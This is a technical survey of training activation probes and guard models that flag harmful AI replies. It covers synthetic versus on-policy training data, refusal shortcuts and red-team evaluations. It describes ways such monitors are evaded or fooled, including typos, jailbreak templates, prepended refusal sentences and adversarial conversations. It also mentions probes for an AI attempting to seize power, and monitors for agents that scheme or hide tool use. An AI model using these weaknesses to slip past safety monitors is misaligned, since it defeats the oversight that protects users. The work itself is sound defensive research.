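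The rule's two largest errors have another cause. The rule can never give more than K, because it assumes that examples of other kinds are useless at worst. It gave 3.1 for conversations in which the assistant keeps answering an earlier question, where the measured R was 32, and 1.9 for the red-team attempts, where the measured R was 16. Individual values of R are noisy, but values this far above K suggest that examples of other kinds can make a probe worse.

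T also doesn't show which test set within a concept needs the most data. It is useful for ranking concepts and for getting a rough multiplier, which a developer working only from generated data should probably round up. Someone building a cyber-misuse probe could generate examples of phishing, malware and network intrusion, label each by kind, and measure T between the kinds. Checkervarty's results don't show what T would be in that case.

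### What more generated data doesn't fix

When trained on real examples of the same kind as the test set, every probe reached a fitted plateau of 0.99–1.00. With generated examples of that kind, the median plateau was 0.84 for "instruction", 0.95 for "high-stakes" and 0.96 for "harmful". These plateaus are the levels the fitted curves approach as examples are added, so more generated examples of the same sort would not close the gap. Some of the advantage of real examples may come from quirks they share with the test set, since both come from the same collection.

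One of the weakest results is on the test set closest to misuse, which compares red-team attempts with ordinary conversations. Probes trained on detailed-prompt data averaged an AUROC of 0.72 there with 80 examples and only 0.74 with 590. Examples written for this test set even worked less well than examples written for a different one. The labels are part of the problem. A language model that checked the contested cases rejected about a sixth of them, mostly because the label reflected the user's request and not the assistant's reply. Still, "harmful" probes need only 80 examples in the sense that more examples add little, and their AUROC on this test set remains poor.

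Better descriptions of the target conversations did raise probe scores. Compared with the general prompt, the detailed prompt added 0.14–0.18 to the scores of "instruction" probes for three of the four generators and 0.03–0.11 to those of "high-stakes" probes, but at most 0.03 to those of "harmful" probes. With the general prompt, extra examples could lower scores. Scores for "instruction" probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B's examples fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

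Checkervarty also had Claude Opus 5 read examples from six of the test sets and write five generation prompts for each set. With 590 training examples, the choice of prompt changed the AUROC on a single test set by as much as 0.23. It hardly changed the half-gain size, as long as the prompt stayed close to the test set's subject. Because Opus had read test examples, this method will probably work less well for a developer who has never seen the target traffic.

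No generator was best throughout. For "instruction", Llama-3.3-70B's detailed examples gave a better probe than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's at 80 examples (0.80 against 0.72), but DeepSeek's were better at 590 (0.93 against 0.88). A generator chosen in a small trial may therefore be the wrong one for the full training set. For "harmful", Llama's examples were the worst of the four at every size from 30 upwards.

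Combining generators didn't reliably help either. When Checkervarty pooled 50 examples from each of the four generators, the average for "high-stakes" rose from 0.84 to 0.94. "Harmful" barely changed, and on four of the six "instruction" test sets the pool did worse than Llama's examples alone. The pool is four times the size of a single set, which explains some of the improvement on "high-stakes". But the 600-example sets showed the same pattern, and at that size more examples from one generator add little.

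In the last method, which was adversarial, one language model wrote conversations designed to fool the current probe, and another judged which attempts had worked. Each successful conversation went into the training set with a lightly edited version that had the opposite label, and the cycle ran ten times. When both models had a description of the test sets, "instruction" probes improved from 0.74 to 0.87, "high-stakes" probes gained 0.05, and "harmful" probes gained less than 0.01. Without the description, "instruction" probes reached only 0.79. No adversarial run beat the best set of prompted examples for its concept, so what the examples are about seems to matter more than whether they target the probe's mistakes.

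Checkervarty also used these adversarial runs to test a version of McKenzie and colleagues' vocabulary filter. Removing the examples that were easiest for a bag-of-words classifier made no measurable difference.

### How far the numbers carry over

The ordering of concepts is based on only three concepts. It held across all four probed models, but nearly all the other experiments used one model, one layer and one probe design, a linear probe with softmax weighting. Design affects how much data a probe needs. McKenzie and colleagues found that a mean probe did best with small training sets, while attention and softmax probes outperformed it only once they had enough data.

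Checkervarty also used between 290 and 1,908 real examples per concept, from the same collections as the test sets, to decide when to stop training. A developer without such data would have to choose the stopping point another way, and might get worse results from the same number of synthetic examples.

Every training and test set in the study had equal numbers of positive and negative examples, unlike production traffic and unlike the data of a developer who has only a handful of harmful examples. The study also reports only AUROC, not detection at a low FPR. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a small drop in AUROC can accompany a large drop in detection at a low FPR. Adding about three ordinary typing errors to each message lowered the AUROC of a probe for malicious prompts only from 0.998 to 0.993, but lowered the share of malicious prompts it caught at an FPR of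 1% from 97.4% to 85.4%. The "few hundredths" of AUROC that "high-stakes" and "harmful" probes lose with 80 examples instead of 590 could therefore be serious in a deployed monitor.

### Breadth or depth

The usual advice is to generate more kinds of example before generating more examples of each kind. Much of the support for this comes from *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A probe trained on one dataset was right 82% of the time on that dataset but 54% on eight others, where guessing would give 50%. Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy on unfamiliar tasks to about 70%, and 10 examples per dataset did about as well as 800.

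Ten examples from each of 41 collections is 410 examples in total, and 10 is within Checkervarty's range of 7 to 17 for the half-gain size of a single kind. Both studies therefore show that a probe needs few examples to learn one kind. At a much larger scale, Anthropic found that a quarter of its exchange data was enough. Checkervarty also shows that the value of breadth depends on the concept. For "high-stakes", a probe trained without the test set's own kind kept 95% of the gain. For "instruction", it lost a third of the gain on generated data and about half on real data.

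Research on lying shows the same contrast within a single concept. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to recognise deliberately false answers to factual questions. On answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs, its AUROC was 0.15, far worse than chance. Changes of style were much easier to cover with training data. Ordinary probes on the same model fell to chance when it spoke like a pirate or in formal academic prose, but a probe trained on four such styles averaged 0.98 on four others. However, the model had answered correctly in 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples, and the probe scored these as highly as the false answers. It may have detected the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself, which would make changes of style easier to overcome.

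A single probe can cover several kinds of example even when probes trained on one kind transfer poorly to others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on one type of true and false statement worked on four other types but were close to chance (about 0.55) at detecting lies told to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all of these types did well on each of them.

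Ying and colleagues also looked for a way to predict transfer from the probes' weights. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one worked on the other's data. A weighted version explained 98%:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on the measure. This fits Checkervarty's finding that different kinds of examples gave nearly unrelated directions for all three concepts, even though the kinds covered each other well in two of them. But the weighted measure needs a trained probe for each kind, and a developer who has those can test one probe on the other's examples instead.

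A large number of sources also doesn't guarantee enough breadth. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes for malicious prompts on 18 existing collections with 105,000 examples. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test examples came from the same collections as the training data, and 0.912 when they came from a collection left out of training. When HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was left out, the probe caught only 43% of its requests. Many of the collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising the source. That isn't the whole explanation, because collections with both classes also showed the gap, and seven standard methods for reducing such shortcuts failed to close it.

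David and colleagues later used 29 collections with 168,440 examples. When they held out whole collections, their probes' AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design. The two studies held out different material, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but the larger and broader training set didn't eliminate the drop in performance. Kramár and colleagues found that probes for Gemini needed both diverse training data and a suitable design.

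A developer can't count on a varied training set to prepare a monitor for a kind of misuse that the set leaves out. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, studied this with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to classify conversations. They took seven types of failure, such as deceiving the user about a failed tool call, and held out each in turn, training one guard model on the other six. For comparison, they trained six guard models on one type each and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. The model trained on all six types did better on two held-out types, scheming and hidden tool use, but the results were similar on most of the others. The comparison somewhat favours the six separate models, since each had its own allowance of false alarms, and guard models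 may not generalise in the same way as probes.

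## Training on replies written by other models

A probe that monitors replies needs harmful replies as training examples, but a guarded model that works as intended rarely writes them. Developers therefore take harmful replies from another model, usually one that doesn't refuse, and run them through the guarded model. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the probe that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built at Anthropic.

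### What replay preserves

Most current language models are causal transformers. They compute the activations for each token from that token and the ones before it, never from later ones. At any given layer,

h_t = F(x_1, x_2, …, x_t; θ)

Here h_t is the activation vector at position t, x_1 to x_t are the tokens so far, and θ is the model's weights. The formula has no term for who wrote the tokens. If the guarded model writes a reply and the developer later replays the same tokens after the same prompt, the activations are the same, apart from small rounding differences. They would also be the same if a person had typed the reply.

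The context has to match exactly, including the system prompt, earlier turns, any hidden reasoning before the reply, and the markers that separate speakers. Leaving out the user's prompt changes the activations and may remove the information that makes a reply harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that a text classifier that read each reply together with its prompt had 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand red-team queries, compared with 0.019 for a pair of classifiers that judged prompts and replies separately.

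Replaying conversations can also introduce formatting errors. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written the earlier replies in a conversation. The software that reloaded the conversations had added hidden tags to some replies, and removing the tags substantially changed the models' answers. A probe could learn to rely on errors like this if they appeared more often in one class than the other.

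The activations also depend on θ, so the developer has to collect them from the model that the probe will monitor. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) fitted probes for harmful completions to chat versions of Mistral and Llama, with an AUROC of about 0.97 or more on the training distribution. On the base versions of the same models, before their training as assistants, the same probes scored only 0.72 and 0.70. The earlier work on distilled models found that some probes still work after a change of model, but a developer can't assume that they will.

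After an update, the developer can replay the stored texts through the new model and refit the probe. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) considers a developer who instead keeps the same probe and threshold. That developer can check the old threshold without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many now reach it.

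### The same harm in different words

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the guarded model answers prompt x with reply y, and q(y|x) the probability that the other writer does. Replay gives the correct activations for any text, and the label depends only on the text. What separates off-policy from on-policy training is how often each text occurs. With off-policy replies, the developer minimises

L_q = E_x E_(y∼q) [ℓ(x, y)]

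but the probe's performance in use depends on

L_π = E_x E_(y∼π) [ℓ(x, y)]

Here ℓ(x, y) is the probe's loss on one exchange, E_x is an average over prompts, and the second E is an average over the given writer's replies. A probe that classified every possible exchange correctly would do well on both. A linear probe can't do that, and training fits it mainly to the texts that occur most often in the training set.

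In theory, the developer could correct for this by giving more weight to replies that the guarded model is likely to write:

L_π = E_x E_(y∼q) [(π(y|x) / q(y|x)) · ℓ(x, y)]

This only works if the other writer sometimes produces every kind of reply that the guarded model does. The weights also become extremely uneven for long replies, so a few replies would dominate the training. A reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if the guarded model gives each token of a 200-token reply a probability 10% higher than the other writer does, the ratio is 1.1^200, or about 190 million.

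Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks a bank's customers into giving up their passwords. A helpful-only model writes only the email, in 40 tokens. The guarded model rarely complies, but when it does, it opens with "Certainly", adds a heading and comments on each paragraph, using 300 tokens in total. Both replies contain the same 30 harmful tokens.

Suppose also that a probe gives the harmful tokens a logit of 4 and all the others −2, then averages the logits. The short reply has a mean of 2.5, which gives a score of 0.92. The long reply has a mean of −1.4, which gives a score of 0.20, so a threshold of 0.5 that worked well on short replies would miss it.

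The short reply also contains words that the guarded model would hardly ever choose. The model might give "Certainly" a probability of 0.8 as the first word and "Dear" only 0.001. Surprisal, the usual measure of how unexpected a token is, equals −ln p, so it is 0.22 for "Certainly" and 6.9 for "Dear". During replay, the guarded model may process many unlikely tokens in a row.

The largest difference is in refusals. The guarded model refuses most plainly harmful requests, whereas developers remove refusals from the training replies. Harmful requests in the training data are therefore paired mainly with harmful answers, so the probe may also flag a harmful request that the guarded model has refused. This is a mistake only if the developer wants to detect harmful replies rather than harmful requests.

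The 2023 proposal for "coup probes" was an early case for off-policy training. These probes would learn from examples written by people to detect an AI's attempt to seize power, even if the AI would almost never write such text. In a small experiment, a probe trained on another model's advice about theft still detected such advice after a jailbreak had made the model it monitored likely to write it.

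### Traces of another writer

A model's activations contain information about whether it is reading its own writing. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model read all the answers. At every token they measured the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one:

H = −Σ p_v ln p_v

Here p_v is the probability the model gives to token v. The entropy is 0 if the model gives all the probability to one token, and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was close to zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and between 0.1 and 0.4 for models with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no gap, so the gap seems to come from the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

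Asvin G. and Lindsey then looked at Llama's activations at layer 21 of 80. They grouped tokens by surprisal and averaged the activations in each group. The averages formed an ordered curve, so the activations encode how unexpected each token was. As a control, they kept the model and chat format the same but replaced Llama's replies with those of a small Qwen model. The directions that represented surprisal and entropy in Llama's own replies were nearly unrelated to the corresponding directions in Qwen's replies.

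Models can also sometimes report that they didn't write a passage. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of inserted passages that argued against its usual preferences as foreign, and never flagged text it had written itself. Whether models flagged a passage depended mainly on a mismatch in style.

Neither study trained a misuse probe, and a probe doesn't necessarily use all the information in the activations. The risk is greatest when one model wrote the harmful replies and another wrote the harmless ones. If a developer took harmful replies from a helpful-only model and harmless ones from the guarded model's logs, a probe could separate them by detecting which model wrote each reply. It would then do well on held-out examples from the same two sources but could fail when the guarded model wrote something harmful. Using the same model to write both classes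 removes this shortcut.

Even then, the scores can shift when a different model writes the replies. Suppose the activations on the guarded model's own replies all differ from those on the training replies by the same vector d. Each logit then changes by w·d. If w·d is −1, a score of 0.88 falls to 0.73, and the probe catches fewer harmful replies at the old threshold even though its AUROC is unchanged. The developer can correct this by choosing a new threshold on the guarded model's own harmless replies. If the change varies between replies, it can also damage the ranking, which a new threshold won't fix.

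### Who wrote Anthropic's training replies

In the constitution pipeline, Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write both the harmful and the harmless replies, so the probe can't use a reply's source to predict its label within the synthetic data. But the training set also contained ordinary harmless text collected from outside contractors, with no harmful counterpart.

Sharma and colleagues don't name the helpful-only model that wrote the training replies. An appendix mentions a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that model wrote answers used to check whether altered test prompts had kept their meaning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say their training data follows the same method, and they don't name the model either. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues do name the models in their earlier probe study. The Claude 3.5 series wrote the examples and Claude 3 Sonnet models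 processed them, but those examples were prompts without replies.

The replies were still off-policy for Claude Sonnet 4, the model that processed them. Claude Sonnet 4 refuses many harmful requests and a helpful-only model rarely does, so their replies to such requests have very different distributions. Their replies to harmless requests may be much more similar. If the training replies came from another Claude model, that model probably had more in common with Claude Sonnet 4 than one from another company would. Anthropic's probe would then be a fairly easy case for off-policy training, and developers who generate replies with a less closely related model might get worse results.

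### Learning from labels on whole exchanges

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues joined the activations from all layers into one vector for each token, and a linear probe turned that vector into a logit, z_t. They tried hard labels, which are the 0 or 1 that the synthetic pipeline assigned to each exchange, and soft labels, which are their text classifier's scores between 0 and 1. With a soft label of 0.7, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probe predicts a probability of 0.7, so the probe can learn that an exchange is borderline. The two kinds of label led to similar performance.

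The probe first averages its logits over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) · (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1))

The researchers used a window of M = 16 tokens. Performance got worse with much shorter or much longer windows. If an exchange has fewer than 16 tokens, the probe averages over those available and makes a single prediction. In use, a running average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number instead of the last 16 logits.

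The loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each position:

L = Σ a_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t))

a_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

BCE is the cross-entropy loss for a yes-or-no label, y is the label for the whole exchange, and both sums run over all positions from M to the end. The weights a_t add up to 1. The constant τ, set to 1 here, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest logits. With a very large τ, all positions count equally, and with a very small τ, only the position with the highest logit counts.

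The weights are needed because each label covers a whole exchange. Without them, if a harmful and a harmless exchange share a harmless opening, the probe scores that opening near 0.5, which minimizes its average loss, −½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p).

For example, a probe might score 100 positions in a harmful exchange, giving the first 80, which are harmless, a logit of −3 and the last 20, which are harmful, a logit of 3. A developer wants these scores, but a plain average of the losses is 2.45 because every position carries the exchange's harmful label. With the weights, the 80 harmless positions together get about 1% of the total weight, and the loss is 0.08.

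If the probe wrongly gives 10 positions in a harmless exchange of the same length a logit of 3, and gives the others −3, the plain average of the losses is 0.35. With the weights, the 10 false alarms get about 98% of the total weight and the loss is 2.98. The penalty needs to be heavy because a single false alarm is enough to block the rest of a reply.

The weights depend on the logit's sign as well as its size. If they depended on size alone, a confident "harmless" score would count as much as a confident "harmful" one, and the probe would again be penalized for scoring the opening correctly.

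The researchers also tried two losses based on the highest score so far, but both did worse than the weighted loss. The two losses reflect how a live monitor works, since it can't take back a decision to stop a reply. But with the simpler one, each training step adjusts the probe only through the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult.

The weighted loss might also make the probe less sensitive to the writer's style, though Cunningham, Wei and colleagues didn't test this. Stock phrases such as "Certainly" appear in both harmful and harmless replies, so the probe should learn to give them low logits, and they would then have little influence on the loss.

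### The red-team test

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used to train classifiers. This split is stricter than dividing exchanges at random, because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. A language model graded each reply for harmful detail, and further filters excluded refusals. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the probe didn't flag the exchange at any point.

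The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe used activations from all layers, and higher when it used fewer. The researchers had set the probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. At the same setting, the probe did better than a small text classifier and almost as well as one about three times larger, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The paper gives no figure for how much more often the probe flagged harmless scientific requests.

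The probe's false negative rate, the share of harmful replies it missed, could be several times its attack success rate of 1.4%, because many attacks fail even without a classifier. When Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of earlier red-team prompts on a helpful-only model with no classifiers, only about 16% produced a sufficiently harmful answer. If the same had been true of the 7,000 exchanges, a success rate of 1.4% would mean that the probe missed about 9% of the harmful replies. This is only an illustration, since the two sets of attacks were different.

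Two features of the test make the result look somewhat better than it is. First, the researchers compared layers, window sizes and losses on this kind of red-team data, so the 1.4% is the best result from several designs, measured on the data used to compare them. Second, an attack counted as blocked even if the probe flagged it only near the end, when the user could have already read part of the answer. Sharma and colleagues checked their text classifiers for this problem on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts. In 117 of them, the user would have received harmful information before the classifier stopped the reply.

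### What the test shows about on-policy replies

The test shows that a probe trained on synthetic exchanges can detect harmful replies that real people obtained from a deployed model, even though both the prompts and the replies differ from the training data. Part of the reason may be that a reply has to contain certain information to be harmful, regardless of its source. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that their text classifiers that read replies did slightly better on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreaks than on familiar ones. They suggest that an unfamiliar prompt can still lead to a familiar kind of answer, and that some jailbreaks also make the model write strange replies that are easier to detect.

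The test replies may not have been on-policy. The probe runs on Claude Sonnet 4, but the paper's earlier red-team campaigns targeted Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the 7,000 exchanges came from those campaigns, other models wrote the replies and the researchers replayed them through Claude Sonnet 4. The test would then show transfer from one off-policy source to another, although the second is much closer to real use.

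The production system provides better evidence. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its probe scores that model's replies as they are generated, so the probe is tested on on-policy text. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The probe's scores determine which exchanges go to the second classifier. If many harmful replies had received low scores, they would have reached the red-teamers, who would probably have found more vulnerabilities.

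This suggests that the probe works for on-policy replies at the loose threshold of a first-stage filter. The argument holds only if Anthropic trained this probe on the same kind of synthetic replies as the probe for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals also stopped some attacks, but the test doesn't show how many.

None of these results shows whether on-policy training would have been better. The 1.4% attack success rate could be close to the best a linear probe can do, or a probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4's own replies might have halved it. The higher flag rate on scientific requests could come from differences between the helpful-only model's scientific writing and Claude Sonnet 4's, from too few advanced scientific examples in the training data, or from the limits of a linear probe.

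None of the studies discussed so far trained the same misuse probe on both on-policy and off-policy replies, so they provide no direct evidence on this question. Checkervarty compared four generators, but all four were off-policy for the study's main model, Gemma 3 27B. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini read only prompts. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used on-policy replies. It gave a model toxic prompts, collected activations while the model wrote up to 64 tokens, and labelled each reply with a separate toxicity classifier. But it did not train a matching probe on another model's replies, and it targeted toxic language rather than help with weapons or cyberattacks.

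A fair comparison would use the same prompts, guarded model, probe design and labelling method, and change only which model wrote the training replies. The developer would then test both probes on new replies from the guarded model, with thresholds set to give both the same low false positive rate. The main difficulty is that the guarded model refuses most harmful prompts, so the two training sets would cover different requests unless the developer kept only the prompts to which both models gave a harmful answer.

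## Training on the guarded model's own replies

On-policy replies are the closest match to deployment that a developer can generate, because they have the same typical length, stock phrases and way of hedging as the replies the probe will classify in use. But if the prompts are invented, they can still differ from what users type, and the model's replies will differ as a result.

### Why harmful replies are scarce

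A safety-trained model refuses most of the requests that would produce the examples a developer needs. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open Google model, 647 harmful requests from three public collections and sampled eight replies to each. The model complied at least once with 60 of the requests (9.3%). Karne also tested three wordings of each request with the same aim. The model answered 12 requests when the wording was blunt, 71 when it was direct and 340 when it only implied the aim.

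At the 9.3% rate, a developer who wants 1,000 answered requests needs to start with about 10,800 requests and sample 86,000 replies. At the rate for blunt wording, the developer needs about 54,000 requests and 431,000 replies. Some older models refuse even more consistently. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that three chat models refused 96–100% of the plainly harmful requests in a standard collection.

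The harmful replies that do turn up come mostly from softly worded requests. This partly matches deployment, where the model also refuses blunt requests. But a new jailbreak can get the model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and the training set will have few examples of those replies.

### When a probe learns to detect refusals

Suppose a developer gives the guarded model 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, keeps every reply, and labels each exchange harmful or harmless according to its prompt. Suppose also that the model complies with 2% of the harmful prompts, close to Karne's figure for bluntly worded prompts, and wrongly refuses 3% of the harmless ones.

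| Prompt | Reply | Exchanges | Label from the prompt | Output of a probe that detects refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 980 | Harmful | Flag |
| Harmful | Harmful help | 20 | Harmful | No flag |
| Harmless | Help | 970 | Harmless | No flag |
| Harmless | Refusal | 30 | Harmless | Flag |

A probe that has learned only to recognise refusals agrees with the label on 1,950 of the 2,000 exchanges. Its FNR is 2%, its FPR is 3% and its AUROC is 0.975, yet it misses all 20 replies that gave harmful help. If the developer counts only those 20 as harmful, the AUROC is about 0.25, which is worse than chance. Testing on held-out exchanges from the same source won't reveal this unless the developer scores the replies that gave harmful help separately. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) deliberately used much the same layout, with refused harmful prompts in one class and harmless prompts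 in the other, to build a probe that predicts refusals.

A probe that reads only the prompt can make the same mistake, because the activations reflect a coming refusal before the model starts its reply. Zhao and colleagues found that at the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but at the last of the fixed chat-template tokens between the request and the reply, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. Their detector, Latent Guard, uses activations from the last token of the request.

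Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested Latent Guard at both positions on 15 models. The detector compares a prompt's activations with two averages, one from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and one from 100 harmless requests that it answered. To measure how closely the scores follow a model's own refusals, they took pairs of models, A and B, and kept only the requests that one refused and the other answered. They then calculated

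Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

Here π_AB is the AUROC with which A's detector separates the requests A refused from those A answered, and π_BA is the corresponding AUROC for B. Π is 0 if the two detectors give every request the same score, because π_BA then equals 1 − π_AB, and it is 1 if each detector perfectly predicts its own model's refusals. Latent Guard had a median Π of 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, the probability that a model's first word begins a refusal had a Π of 0.45.

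Mishra and colleagues then tested detection on 2,248 reworded requests. They set each threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The models refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% at the end of the request and 44% just before the reply, but a simple refusal direction did equally well just before the reply. Much of the apparent gain over the models' own refusals came from refusals that the researchers' labelling method had missed.

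Training a linear probe on more examples labelled by harm made it depend less on refusal. Measured just before the reply, its Π on the reworded requests fell from 0.25 with 100 examples per class to 0.12 with 2,000. But the probe also lost its advantage over the model's own refusals, so removing the refusal confound doesn't by itself produce a good detector of harm.

Part of the difficulty is that a request's wording affects both the model's reply and the probe's score. Karne trained probes on harm labels for 3,000 prompts, without selecting prompts by whether the model had refused them. At a false positive rate of 1%, the linear probe caught 67% of the indirectly worded requests that the model refused but only 21% of those it answered. Softer wording weakened the model's internal signal of harm and made the model more likely to comply. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) found a similar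 weakness when requests kept their wording but were placed inside a jailbreak template. Probes trained on plain prompts caught about 95% of plain harmful requests but between 64% and 87% of the same requests inside a template, depending on the model.

Labelling the reply instead of the prompt reverses the shortcut, because a refusal now predicts "harmless". In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined WildGuardMix, a widely used training set for text classifiers, which labels all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts "unharmful". They tested a classifier trained on this data by adding a sentence to the start of harmful test replies. For 38% of these replies, at least one of three refusal sentences changed the classifier's output from "harmful" to "unharmful", compared with 0.7% for three neutral sentences.

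Two classifiers trained on data with more varied safe replies, including explanations of the danger and offers of other help, were much less sensitive to refusal phrases. These were text classifiers, but training a probe on the same labels rewards the same reliance on those phrases. A training set for a reply probe therefore needs harmful replies that contain refusal phrases and harmless replies that decline without them. Checkervarty's refusal test set wouldn't expose this shortcut, because it pairs each harmful reply with a refusal written from a template, and a probe could separate the two by recognising the template.

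### Where developers get harmful replies

**Red-team transcripts** are the most direct source of harmful replies. Testers write prompts to get past the model's refusals, so these prompts draw harmful replies more often than plain requests do. When Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of red-team prompts on a safety-trained model without classifiers, about 14% drew a reply at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's.

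The guarded model writes these replies, but the attack affects how it writes. A tester may ask for coded language, an odd format or a very long answer, none of which is common in ordinary use. Attacks can also make the content worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a graduate-level science test fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. A probe trained mainly on such transcripts may learn to detect signs of a jailbreak and miss a fluent harmful answer to a request that needed no jailbreak.

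The replies a developer collects also depend on which system the testers attacked. If a classifier was blocking some replies and the developer kept only those that reached the testers, the set leaves out the replies it blocked. If the testers attacked an earlier model, the replies are off-policy for the current one.

**Incidents found in deployment** are real exchanges between users and a deployed model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, though this may not have included training probes on the conversations.

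Misuse incidents are few, and a developer can collect only those that somebody noticed. If an existing monitor found them, a new probe trained on them will tend to miss the same kinds of misuse that the monitor misses. A harmful operation can also include many harmless replies, such as help with formatting a spreadsheet, so a single label for the whole account is too coarse for a probe that judges single exchanges. In older incidents, the replies may have come from a previous model rather than the guarded one.

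A version of the model trained without refusals can supply far more examples than the guarded model. Its replies are still off-policy, but they are likely to be closer to the guarded model's than an unrelated model's would be, if the two versions share most of their training.

The largest remaining difference is in partial answers. A deployed model that doesn't refuse outright may leave out important steps, give only general information or change the subject. Mishra and colleagues had 135 replies to harmful prompts audited, all of which a simple method had counted as answers. Only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the rest were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unusual words. A model without refusal training is unlikely to write such replies, so its output would include few borderline cases for training a probe.

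The developer still has to replay these replies through the guarded model, although the activations of the two versions may not differ much. Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its internal signal of harmfulness.

Karne's indirect requests also got answers from the guarded model itself, with no unusual format or second model. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. For 297 of these, two graders both found at least one harmful answer. These replies may be the closest to ordinary writing, but they cover only the subjects on which softer wording works.

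### Labelling the request or the reply

An exchange can count as harmful because the request has a harmful aim or because the reply gives real help towards that aim. For the 1,000 harmful prompts in the earlier table, these two definitions disagree on 980 exchanges, all of them refusals. A probe for harmful requests should flag those exchanges, but a probe for harmful replies should not.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested this disagreement with language models that monitor AI agents by reading text. They took 548 records of agents carrying out harmful tasks and made three "refusal twins" of each, which copy the record up to a certain point and then have the agent refuse.

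Monitors told to judge the agent's actions separated the harmful records from the twins in which the agent refused at the first harmful step with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91. Most of these monitors still flagged 28–48% of those twins, although the researchers had allowed a false positive rate of 10%. A monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation typically gave the refusal message itself a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10.

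Pramod and colleagues count a flag as a false alarm when the agent refuses at the first harmful step. This makes sense if a flag interrupts the conversation, because the agent has already withheld its help. A developer looking for accounts that repeatedly try to misuse a service may want those flags, because even failed attempts help identify such accounts. The two uses require different labels for the same refusals, so the developer has to choose one use or train two probes.

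Judging how much help a reply gives is harder than judging a request. Sharma and colleagues used rubrics, which they built by having a model without safeguards answer each forbidden question and a language model list the important points in those answers. A second model checked how many of the points a new reply contained. In the red-team competition, a reply counted as harmful if it scored at least half the average score of the unrestricted answers. For example, if those averaged 8 points out of 12, a reply would need 4.

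For later automated tests, Sharma and colleagues lowered the required coverage to a quarter of the topics in the unrestricted answers but added more checks. A language model first translated any encoded text into plain English. The reply also had to cover at least two distinct harmful topics, pass a filter for refusals and answer the original question. The last condition matters because testers often change the question until the answer is harmless. Kramár and colleagues similarly keep only the disguised prompts that still draw a harmful reply.

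A rubric measures how much of the expected information an answer contains, which is only a proxy for how much it helps. The very long answers that did well in the competition earned points by covering many topics, and many were much less useful than their scores suggested. Graders also had trouble telling general knowledge from instructions someone could act on. A probe trained on these labels could learn to flag long technical writing.

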